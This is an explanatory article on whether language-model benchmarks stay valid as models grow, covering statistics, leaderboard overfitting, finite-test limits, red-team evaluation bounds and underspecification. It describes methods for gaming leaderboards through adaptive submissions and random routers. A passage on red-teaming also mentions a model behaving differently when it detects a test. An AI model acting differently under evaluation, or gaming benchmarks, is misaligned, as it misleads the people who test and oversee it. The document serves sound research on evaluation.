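# Whether benchmarks built for small language models remain valid for large ones

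## What a benchmark score is taken to show, and why model size might undermine it

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Researchers measure what a model can do, and compare it with other models, by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Several well-known benchmarks date from about 2018 to 2020, when the typical model was small by present standards and researchers trained it separately for each task. In this debate, "small model" means a model of that period and kind, and the usual example is Google's BERT, released in 2018. "Large model" means one of the general-purpose systems that followed, which users direct with written instructions called prompts. Some researchers argue that tests made for small models cannot be trusted on large ones, because a large model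 can behave in far more ways than the tests check.

### How the early tests worked

The best-known test of the period was the General Language Understanding Evaluation, or GLUE (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018). It combines nine English tasks from existing datasets, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a film review is favourable.

Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) is a typical benchmark task. Each item is a pair of texts, and the model has to decide whether the second follows from the first. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper on GLUE's successor, gives an example. The first text reports that Dana Reeve, widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer at 44. The second states that Christopher Reeve had an accident. The right answer is "does not follow" because nothing in the first text implies the accident, although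 it did happen.

The GLUE team merged the pairs from four earlier competitions and divided them into a training split of about 2,500 pairs and a test split of about 3,000. A research group took a model already trained on general text and fine-tuned it, which meant training it further on the 2,500 pairs and their answers. The group then ran the model on the test pairs and uploaded the output to the GLUE website, which returned the model's accuracy, the share of pairs it got right. The model's average over the nine tasks determined its place on a public leaderboard. Guessing gets about half of the RTE pairs right, and the GLUE team's baseline models scored between 50% and 59%. By the middle of 2019 the best model scored 86.3%, nearly eight points below the estimate for people.

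The same thing happened to GLUE as a whole, but faster. The best baseline in April 2018 averaged 70.0. BERT reached 80.2, and by early July 2019 the top score was 88.4, above the 87.1 estimated for people without special training. The SuperGLUE paper had introduced eight harder tasks that May. It collected about 30 task proposals from other researchers and discarded those with licensing problems or too little room for improvement. It then tested the rest on a BERT-based model and human volunteers, and dropped any that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for the model. About a year later, the best models were at roughly human level on SuperGLUE too.

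*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test, now known as MMLU, that differed from earlier benchmarks in both content and procedure. It has 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The model is not fine-tuned on a training split. Instead, the tester gives it a prompt with up to five worked examples, followed by the question, and takes as its answer whichever of the letters A to D the model assigns the highest probability. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got 43.9% right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

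### What can be read off a score

RTE pairs are meant to measure a wider ability, drawing inferences from text. Psychologists call the ability or trait behind a test its construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects that construct. The GLUE paper includes an example of how it can fail. Most of the baseline models did fairly well on diagnostic sentences about universal claims, such as "all those affected", but when Wang and colleagues looked at the sentences, reacting to the word "all" often seemed to be enough. A good result on those sentences is therefore poor evidence that a model grasps what a universal claim implies.

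GLUE's test items were far removed from the construct they were taken to measure from the start. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces how particular tasks came to serve as a general marker of progress, based on the suggestion that success at them was at least a step towards full language understanding. This concern does not depend on model size and would apply to BERT as much as to any later model.

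Discriminative power is a different property. It is a test's capacity to tell apart models that differ in the ability measured. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bad model and a dreadful one that both score 0% on a hard test, so the test cannot rank them. This happened in GLUE's task on what a pronoun refers to. No baseline beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer, and the GLUE paper lists 65.1 for every baseline. The same problem can occur at the top of the scale, where two models of unequal ability both get nearly everything right.

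Small gaps between scores may also be due to chance. The standard error of a score is how much it would typically vary if the testers drew a fresh set of items of the same kind. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. At 86.3% on 3,000 RTE pairs, this is 0.6 percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily be chance. (The SuperGLUE paper reuses the same data but lists 300 test pairs, presumably by mistake. With 300, the standard error would be 2.0 points.) MMLU has at least 100 test questions per subject, and a model that gets half of 100 questions right has a standard error of 5 points. The standard error covers only the variation from drawing different items, so it can be tiny even when a test measures the wrong construct.

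### Counting the ways a model could behave

Large models may have more ways to pass a benchmark than small ones. We can make this precise by treating a model's behaviour as a mathematical function that pairs each possible input with an output. The hypothesis space of a kind of model is the set of all functions that a model of that kind could learn through training.

Such sets grow quickly even in toy cases. If the input is *n* bits and the output is yes or no, there are 2^*n* possible inputs. A function can assign either answer to each input independently, so there are 2^(2^*n*) functions. Two bits give four inputs and 16 functions, including "both bits are 1", "at least one is 1" and "always no". Four bits give 16 inputs and 65,536 functions, and five bits give more than four billion functions.

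These totals are upper limits, and a given kind of model may fall short of them. The simplest artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the sum passes a cut-off. It can compute 14 of the 16 two-bit functions, all except "exactly one bit is 1" and its opposite.

The number of parameters does not determine the size of the hypothesis space, though in the networks people actually use, more parameters generally mean a wider space. The neuron just described has three parameters, two weights and a cut-off, and each can take endlessly many values, yet all those settings yield only 14 functions. Extra parameters may also add no functions. For example, several stacked layers that only multiply and add, with no cut-off between them, can compute only what a single such layer could.

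A subtler confusion concerns prompts. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, point out that prompts alone can get GPT-3 to do a passable job on a wide range of tasks, many of which nobody explicitly trained it to do. All that variety belongs to one function, because the prompt is part of the input. The four-bit case makes this concrete. Treat the first two bits as the prompt and the last two as the data. A single function can then compute "both are 1" under the prompt 00, "at least one is 1" under 01, "exactly one is 1" under 10 and "always no" under 11. It shows four behaviours and is still one function out of 65,536. (Any of the 16 two-bit functions could go with each of the four prompts, and 16 × 16 × 16 × 16 is again 65,536.)

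The complaint that a large model "can behave in far more ways" has two possible meanings. It may mean that training could have produced any of a vast number of functions, and the tester does not know which one it produced. The difficulty is then judging how well results on the tested items predict results on untested ones. Or it may mean that the finished model does many different things on request, so there are more tasks to test. Writers on the subject shift between these two meanings, although evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

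### Why size alone is a poor guide

The word "large" is also a problem, because a model with more parameters does not always score higher. In the first MMLU results, the GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters all scored about 25%, the level of guessing, and only the 175-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher. But UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% and beat the largest GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% on MMLU, 7.6 points more than the much larger Gopher.

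Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, has since made a similar point about computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's record of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and some of those models set performance records. Kaplan credits this efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that the amount of computation spent on training is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do. The Radar Digital article also gives his figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, which predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training but scored 130,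 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The later stage of training, by trial and reward, can raise abilities considerably without any improvement in the first.

Kaplan is writing about training computation, not the number of parameters, though people use both to measure scale. Neither predicts by itself what a model can do. The case against old benchmarks is therefore better understood as applying to capable, general-purpose models, whatever their parameter count, and it would be a mistake to look for a count above which a test stops being valid.

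### The argument, step by step

Set out in order, the reasoning goes as follows.

1. The makers of the early benchmarks chose items that small models got wrong.
2. A large model has many more ways of getting those items right than a small model had, and not all of them involve the ability the test is meant to measure.
3. A pass by a large model is therefore weaker evidence of that ability.
4. Top scores, moreover, no longer separate large models from one another.
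5. Tests for large models must therefore cover more tasks.

Step 3 is a claim about validity and step 4 a claim about discrimination, and either can be true while the other is false. If professional mathematicians took a primary-school addition test, they would all get full marks, which would be good evidence that they can add but no use for ranking them. Conversely, suppose the word "all" gives away most of the answers in an inference test. Models that pick up on the word more reliably will score higher, so the test will spread the models out and rank them in much the same order each time, but the ranking will reflect their sensitivity to that word. Discrimination fails once models become good enough, however they improve, so the failure need not involve the size of the hypothesis space, whereas the validity claim does depend on step 2.

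The premise that these benchmarks were built around the weaknesses of small models holds better for some than for others. It is documented for SuperGLUE, whose selection procedure removed tasks that were too easy for a BERT-based model. It is only partly true of GLUE. Wang and colleagues wanted difficult tasks and passed over some that were close to solved, but they also wanted variety, and they used datasets that other people had built for other purposes. The premise hardly applies to MMLU. Students collected its questions from freely available sources, including practice material for medical licensing and graduate admission exams, which were written to distinguish between human candidates. If MMLU has lost its value for large models, the reason cannot be that it was designed around BERT's weaknesses.

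Some people who otherwise sympathise with the argument object to step 2. A model fine-tuned on a benchmark's training split can learn accidental cues in that dataset, which then help it on the test split. A prompted model has not trained on that split, and Hendrycks and colleagues counted this as an advantage of testing with prompts because it removes the chance to rely on a dataset's spurious cues. On that view, the fine-tuned small models could more easily score well without having the ability being tested. The objection seems right about cues peculiar to one training split, but it does not apply to cues that are common in text generally, or to items that a model met in its general training data.

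Most people who make this argument defend only part of it. Hendrycks and colleagues observed that models had matched or passed people on one benchmark after another while remaining well below them in overall language understanding, and concluded that the benchmarks were missing important facets of it. They responded with a broader test, covering 57 subjects where GLUE had nine tasks. BIG-bench, a later collection, went further and invited the whole research community to contribute tasks. Bommasani and colleagues focused on the models, writing of "unmapped capabilities" and noting that a specific system with specific users is easier to reason about than a model that others may adapt to unforeseen uses. This supports the idea that there is more to test, but it does not show that existing tests mislead about what they do cover.

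*Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, an April 2025 survey by Cao, Hong and colleagues, makes the broadest version of the argument. It says that performance improves "seemingly without bound" as developers add parameters, data and computation, but test sets can't keep growing because running them would cost too much. The result is a growing mismatch between what models can do and what tests can cover, which the survey calls the evaluation generalization issue. The survey adds that prompting removes the old boundaries between tasks, so every prompt can count as a separate task. It also links the mismatch to unfair comparisons. If a test covers only a small part of what models can do, a model that happened to memorise that part during training gets a larger advantage than its real ability warrants.

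In the survey, "without bound" covers two kinds of growth. Models get better at a given task, as when accuracy on a set of grade-school arithmetic problems rose from 74% to 95% within two years, and they also become able to do more tasks. Improvement on a fixed task pushes scores towards the ceiling, so the test loses its power to distinguish between models. Harder items of the same sort might be enough to fix that, but they would not help with the growing range of tasks, which leaves more and more of a model's behaviour outside the test. Cao and colleagues propose going beyond the fixed test set with methods such as predicting a larger model's results from those of smaller ones, or measuring how much of its internal machinery a model uses to reach an answer, on the theory that using less of it for the same result is a sign of greater ability.

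## How many tests it takes to check a model that could behave in many ways

Testers most commonly use a benchmark to estimate how often a model correctly answers one kind of question. The number of questions they need for this does not depend on what else the model can do.

Suppose a tester has one finished model and a huge pool of inference questions like those in RTE. The model has a true accuracy on the pool, which the tester could learn exactly only by asking every question in it. Instead, the tester draws *n* questions at random and scores the answers. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that the measured accuracy is more than ε away from the true one. That chance is at most 2·exp(−2ε²*n*), where exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. If the tester accepts a risk δ of such an error, solving for *n* gives

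*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

An error of at most 3 percentage points at 95% confidence (ε = 0.03, δ = 0.05) requires about 2,050 questions, which is ln(40)/0.0018. An error of at most 1 point requires nine times as many, about 18,400.

The formula has no term that depends on the model. Each question is scored 1 or 0, and the inequality concerns only the average of *n* independent scores. A trained model answers a fixed share of the pool correctly, and a random sample estimates that share as well for GPT-3 as for a single artificial neuron with three parameters. The other functions that training might have produced do not matter, because the tester is sampling the behaviour of the one it did produce. A large model therefore does not need a longer test of average accuracy just because its hypothesis space is larger.

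However, this result applies only to a model's average performance on the pool the questions came from, and only if nobody chose the model based on its results on those questions.

### When many models share one test

Each model on a leaderboard has a small chance of getting a misleading score. The chance that at least one of *k* scores is misleading is at most the sum of the separate chances. For *k* models fixed in advance, *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) therefore multiplies Hoeffding's limit by *k*, which gives 2*k*·exp(−2ε²*n*). With 1,000 models, about 5,900 questions are enough to keep every score within 3 points of its true value at 95% confidence. A million models would take only about 9,700, because the number of questions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

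The size of the hypothesis space matters if developers train the model on the test questions. Training could pick any function in the space because it happens to suit those questions, so *k* has to count every function, and each doubling of the space adds 385 questions. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, have 2^(2.8 trillion) possible settings, for which the formula gives about 10^15 questions. That is an upper bound, since many settings compute the same function and training does not search them all, but no benchmark has close to that many questions. Researchers therefore try to keep test questions out of training.

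A developer tuning a model sees only its score, changes the model and submits it again. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies directly, because the later models depend on earlier scores, and those scores carry information about the particular questions in the test.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a competition whose hidden answers are all yes or no. The attacker submits *k* random lists of answers, keeps those that the leaderboard scores as at least half right, and takes a majority vote of the kept lists on each question. The kept lists agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. If the leaderboard uses *n* hidden answers, the final list's score beats guessing by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*n*), although the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. In a simulation with 12,000 random answers, the leaderboard used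 4,000, and the attacker's list did no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

One remedy is to publish a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, so that the developer never sees small chance fluctuations. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives another method, with a proof that it protects a held-out set against overfitting even when analysts choose each new hypothesis based on earlier results.

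Ordinary tuning has done much less damage than a deliberate attack can. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in 1,785 submissions to a real contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* reports the same for more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had been tuning against for almost ten years, using the original sources and selection procedure. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The newer and better models tended to lose the least, though they should have lost the most if their progress had come from tuning to the old images.

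Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to slightly harder images in the new sets. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain about one percentage point of the drop, so an unintended difference in how people selected the images mattered more than ten times as much as sampling error. Hoeffding's calculation doesn't account for such differences because it assumes random draws from a defined pool, and MMLU's questions were gathered by hand rather than drawn that way.

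Reusing a test may also cause less overfitting when the test has more possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) identifies the number of classes as an important factor. Yes-or-no tasks such as RTE would therefore be more vulnerable to overfitting than ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured how tuning on test questions affects scores and rankings on RTE and two other yes-or-no tasks from GLUE, as part of an experiment with 36,000 trained models. They used eight BERT-like models with 12 to 142 million parameters. In each run, they fine-tuned a model under 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and picked the best combination using either separate validation questions or the test questions themselves. Picking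 on the test questions raised RTE scores by 1.3 to 2.8 points. When every model was tuned this way, the RTE ranking did not change, and the top model on each of the three tasks stayed the same. When only one model was tuned this way, it overtook a rival in 14 of 24 cases. This suggests that old GLUE rankings hold up, provided the groups behind them all tuned in the same way. However, random search is a mild form of tuning, because it doesn't use earlier scores to decide which settings to try next.

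Current benchmarks for large models often publish results for each task as well as an overall score, which gives developers more to tune against. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that this can require a much larger test. In their setting, users may weight the tasks as they like, and the test must correctly report the best score so far under any weighting. For a fixed number of tasks, the required test size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches the order of that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

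They also attacked snapshots of four language-model benchmarks. Their entries were "routers" that send each question to one of two existing models by a random rule, and the final entry took a majority vote of the rules that had done well. In 95% of trials with task-by-task feedback, the final router came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones, compared with 49% when the benchmark published only new overall records. These attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development. Still, a benchmark that covers more tasks and reports on each may become unreliable sooner.

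### The cost of covering many tasks

People usually go beyond a model's average score on one pool of questions and claim that it can do arithmetic or that it behaves safely. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) sets out what it would take to support such claims.

In this framework, a task is a source of items and a judge that scores the answers. A task family is the set of tasks the claim is about. A capability is any property that depends only on the distribution of the model's scored responses on those tasks, such as its error rate on each task or the highest of those rates. The tester asks a finite number of questions, may choose each one based on earlier answers, and may use questions from outside the family, but cannot inspect the model's internals. The test succeeds if, for every model in the class under consideration, its estimate of the capability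 is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.

Wu and colleagues first consider a tester who wants a model's error rate on each of *m* separate sources of questions, which they call environments. If nothing connects the sources, the tester needs on the order of *m*/ε² questions. To prove this, they let each source consist of a single question, which the model gets wrong at random with probability either ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε, chosen by a separate coin toss for each question. Telling the two probabilities apart takes on the order of 1/ε² repetitions of a question, and the results for one question don't help with the others. Asking only for the worst error rate doesn't reduce the number of questions needed, because any of the sources might be the worst.

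If MMLU's 14,079 questions were random draws, they would be enough to estimate a model's average accuracy to within 1.1 points at 95% confidence. By Hoeffding's formula with *k* = 57, estimating its accuracy in all 57 subjects to within 3 points at the same time would take about 4,300 questions per subject, or 245,000 in total.

Here a general-purpose model does need more testing than a fine-tuned BERT. The reason is that people make claims about many more of its tasks, and the size of its hypothesis space plays no part in the calculation. (A tester who wants only the average over all the tasks can sample the tasks themselves and avoid the factor *m*.)

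The tester needs fewer questions when the sources overlap, because one answer can then count towards several of them. The tester draws questions from a shared pool *q*. To estimate the error rate on source *p*, the tester weights each answer by *p*/*q*, which is how many times likelier the question is in that source than in the pool. Very uneven weights make the estimate noisy. Wu and colleagues measure the unevenness with the χ²-divergence, the average over the pool of (*p*/*q* − 1)². The χ²-radius, *V*, is the largest divergence for any source when the pool is chosen to make that largest value as small as possible. With that pool, the tester needs at most on the order of (1 + *V*)·ln(*m*/δ)/ε² questions.

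If the *m* sources have no questions in common, the best pool mixes them equally. Each source then has weight *m* on its own questions and 0 on all others, so *V* is *m* − 1 and the number of tests needed is again roughly proportional to *m*. If each source is instead a different half of one shared pool, the weights are 2 and 0. Both differ from 1 by exactly 1, so *V* is at most 1 however many sources there are. The number of tests needed then grows only with the logarithm of *m*, and Wu and colleagues prove that no testing method can do better in general.

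This is harder to apply to real tasks because the tester has to know how likely each question is in each source. Recht and colleagues point out that researchers usually lack a precise definition of the distribution behind even a single dataset.

### Why a clean record cannot rule out a few failures

The claim that a model can add usually means that it adds correctly whatever the numbers are, not just that it scores well on average. Wu and colleagues prove that a tester cannot, in general, establish such a claim by questioning the model from outside unless they ask a sizeable share of all possible questions.

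Suppose each input is *b* bits long, so that there are 2^*b* inputs, and a tester wants to estimate how many of them the model fails on, to within *M*. The theorem covers models built as circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. If *T*·(2*M* + 1) is at most a quarter of 2^*b*, then any tester limited to *T* questions has less than a 2/3 chance of getting within *M* of the true count on at least one circuit up to a given size. This holds as long as the size limit is at least a fixed multiple of *b*, so that some simple faulty circuits are included.

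An addition test shows how the proof works. Two numbers from 0 to 1,023 take ten bits each, or 20 bits in total, so there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. With *M* = 10, a coin toss decides whether the tester gets an adder that is always correct or one that fails on 21 consecutive inputs from a random starting point, such as 613 + 200 to 613 + 220. The limit on *T* is 262,144 divided by 21, or 12,483 questions.

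Both adders give the same answers until the tester hits a failure, so choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help find one. The chance that any of the 12,483 questions lands in the hidden interval is at most 12,483 × 21 / 1,048,576, or just under one quarter, so the faulty adder passes every question at least three quarters of the time. The tester must still estimate the number of failures when every answer is correct. An estimate of 10 or less is off by more than 10 for the faulty adder, and an estimate above 10 is off by more than 10 for the faultless one. The overall chance of error is therefore at least ½ × ¾, or 3/8, with a low estimate and at least ½ with a high one. Both exceed the permitted 1/3. Choosing questions at random doesn't help either, because a random procedure is a mixture of fixed ones, each of which fails at least 3/8 of the time.

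The number of tests needed grows rapidly with the length of the inputs. For two 20-bit numbers, which go up to about a million, 13 billion correct answers would not be enough to tell the two adders apart.

The faulty adder is still right on 99.998% of sums, so an ordinary accuracy score would describe it almost perfectly. The theorem is an objection to treating an error-free test record as proof that a model never fails, not to using benchmark averages.

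The theorem is also weak support for the idea that tests lost their validity as models grew. The faulty circuit only has to check whether the input is at least some number *a* and at most *a* + 20, and the number of gates it needs grows in proportion to the number of input bits. Once a class of models includes circuits of that size, the proof holds, and adding billions more functions to the class does not strengthen it. The theorem covers circuits, and Wu and colleagues say only that they expect similar results for neural networks and transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. If they are right, the problem applies as much to a small network that can make the two comparisons as to a large one.

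Structure that connects the tested inputs with the untested ones would help a tester. Wu and colleagues give parity functions as an example. A parity function outputs whether the number of 1s in a fixed set of input bits is odd. Suppose the tester knows that the model computes some parity function and wants to check that it is the right one. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, because some bit belongs to one function's set but not the other's, and flipping that bit changes only that function's output. The inputs therefore form pairs in which the functions agree on one input and disagree on the other. Each random test has an even chance of exposing a wrong function, so *k* tests miss it with probability 2^(−*k*), which is less than one in a million for 20 tests.

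With 20 input bits there are 1,048,576 parity functions. The hidden-interval example has 1,048,557 possible failure patterns, one for each starting point plus the pattern with no failures. The two families are almost the same size, yet 20 random questions are enough for the parity functions and 12,483 are too few for the hidden interval. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) gives a formula by which 30 random examples identify the parity function a model computes with probability 99.9%. The number of tests a model needs therefore depends much less on how many functions it might compute than on whether a wrong function has to be wrong often.

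### How rare a failure can be and still escape

Testers usually have no such structure to rely on, but they can still put a limit on the failure rate. A model that fails on a share *p* of inputs passes *n* independent random tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. That probability drops to 5% when *p* is about ln(20)/*n*, or 3/*n*, so if a model passes all *n* tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. If the 12,483 sums had been drawn at random, passing them all would still have allowed up to about 240 failures among the million, far more than the faulty adder's 21.

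Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to safety tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that produces nothing harmful on any of them may still do so at a rate of up to 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur also works out how often a model with a given harm rate would pass every prompt:

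| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses these figures partly to defend benchmarks against people who think they are nearly worthless. Benchmarks work well for fairly common harms. A clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%, so it is good evidence that the model tested is the safer one. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, which makes it weak evidence.

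Prompts in real test sets are often variations on a few templates, so they are not independent. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*c* − 1)ρ, where *c* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts would count as about 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, that raises the limit from 0.57% to about 2%.

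The limit also applies only to prompts like the tested ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmark prompts may be closer to what real attackers write.

A more searching test can provide as much evidence as thousands of extra prompts. A hypothetical team of expert attackers might succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, that result is nine times as likely with the acceptable model, and Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. A real team would have to measure its own success rates on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable,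 and the measurement would be too optimistic if a model behaved differently when it detected a test.

### Whether training produces models that fail in this way

One objection to Wu and colleagues is that they chose the hidden interval to defeat the tester, whereas real networks are trained, and training may favour well-behaved functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) offers some evidence for this, from an experiment on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^128 functions from seven bits to one, about 3 followed by 38 zeros. The researchers set the network's parameters at random many times and recorded which function it computed each time. The functions that came up often were all simple, by a measure based on how far a computer can compress the list of outputs.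 If every function had been equally likely, simple ones would almost never have appeared.

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews more evidence of this kind and reports that the bias holds for many ways of setting the initial parameters. The bias disappears in the chaotic regime, where small changes to an input have large effects inside the network. In the extreme case, all functions become equally likely.

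If networks nearly always learn functions from a tiny, simple part of the hypothesis space, the sheer number of other possible functions is no reason for concern. But a network could still have the hidden interval of failures, because "fail from *a* to *a* + 20" is itself a simple rule.

As a rough calculation, suppose that each extra bit in the shortest description of a function halves the probability that training produces it. Stating where the interval begins takes about 20 bits, which makes each particular faulty adder about a million times less likely. There are also about a million starting points, so the two factors cancel. The total probability of a hidden interval somewhere is lower than that of a faultless adder only because of the few bits needed to say that there is an exception, and it doesn't shrink as the inputs get longer. A bias towards simplicity would have to be stronger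 than this, or of a different kind, to rule out such failures.

The networks in these experiments are also very different from large language models. The counts of Boolean functions come from small, untrained networks with random parameters. The 2018 paper does find signs of the same bias in more realistic networks, but a chatbot goes through several stages of training on text and feedback, and an initial preference for simple functions does not show what the later stages add.

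To answer the theorem, defenders of finite tests would need to show that when training produces a wrong function, that function fails often. If every wrong function likely to come out of training failed on at least 1% of inputs, 299 random tests would expose it with 95% probability. If some failed on only 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000. Simplicity does not guarantee either failure rate. A simple function can be wrong, as with a model that reacts to the word "all", or it can match the right function on every test item and differ elsewhere. In small domains, researchers can test every input. For example, they can give a trained model all of a million sums and see whether its mistakes are spread widely or concentrated in narrow pockets that a random test would miss.

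## Models with the same score and different behaviour

Training involves chance, because some parameters start at random values and the training examples are presented in random order. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. Researchers can repeat the training with only the seed changed to get a second model that the same procedure could equally well have produced. If the two models get the same test score but behave differently elsewhere, the score does not determine which function a model computes.

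In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They distinguish this from cases in which a misleading cue improves the score, such as a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had made around lesions they judged cancerous. Any accurate model trained on those pictures would probably pick up the marks, so repeated runs would share the same fault, whereas repeated runs of an underspecified procedure have different faults.

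In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained on ImageNet with only the random seed changed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on the distorted ones. Any two copies disagreed on about 16% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, but on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

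*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the volume of *H*′ divided by the volume of *H*. *H* is the hypothesis space, and *H*′ is the largest part of it whose members all have low error on the training and validation data but disagree with one another on nearly every input from elsewhere. The requirement to disagree is too strict for yes-or-no tasks if taken literally, since at least two of any three models must give the same answer to a given input. In practice, Teney and colleagues count how many models they can train to similar accuracy while forcing each to rely on different features.

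Because the measure is a share, it need not rise as the hypothesis space grows. We can see this with functions of a few bits if we drop the condition about disagreement. A test of ten four-bit inputs leaves six of the 16 inputs free, so 64 of the 65,536 functions pass. A test of ten five-bit inputs leaves 22 of the 32 free, so about four million of the four billion functions pass. In both cases the share is one in 1,024, and a passing function picked at random gets half of the untested inputs right on average. The larger space contains far more functions that pass the test but fail on other inputs, but we can't infer from that count how often training returns one of them.

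### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen ran the best-known language experiment of this kind in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a GLUE task in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

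Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI questions held back from training. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions, and all 100 copies answered 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly.

McCoy and colleagues then ran the copies on HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a diagnostic set that separates grammatical understanding from three shortcuts that tend to work on MNLI. The shortcut being tested gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. A model that always takes the shortcut scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, while guessing scores 50% on both. The copies did very well on the first half. Their results on the second half were as follows.

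| Shortcut: answer "follows" if the second sentence… | Pair on which the shortcut fails | Lowest and highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 5% to 55% | 28% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 1% to 14% | 5% |
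| is a complete grammatical unit of the first (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 3% to 24% | 13% |

The spread was even wider on some simple constructions. When the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", one copy got every item wrong and another got 66% right. Their MNLI scores would have given a developer almost no basis for choosing between them.

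McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many parameter settings that fit the data equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one it reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. The copies that handled word overlap correctly and those that failed to were in separate basins, which are regions of parameter settings with low training error.

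D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with the larger version of BERT, pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each pretrained model 20 times. MNLI scores ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, and the rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was only 0.07. Differences arose in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the final layer was not the only source of variation.

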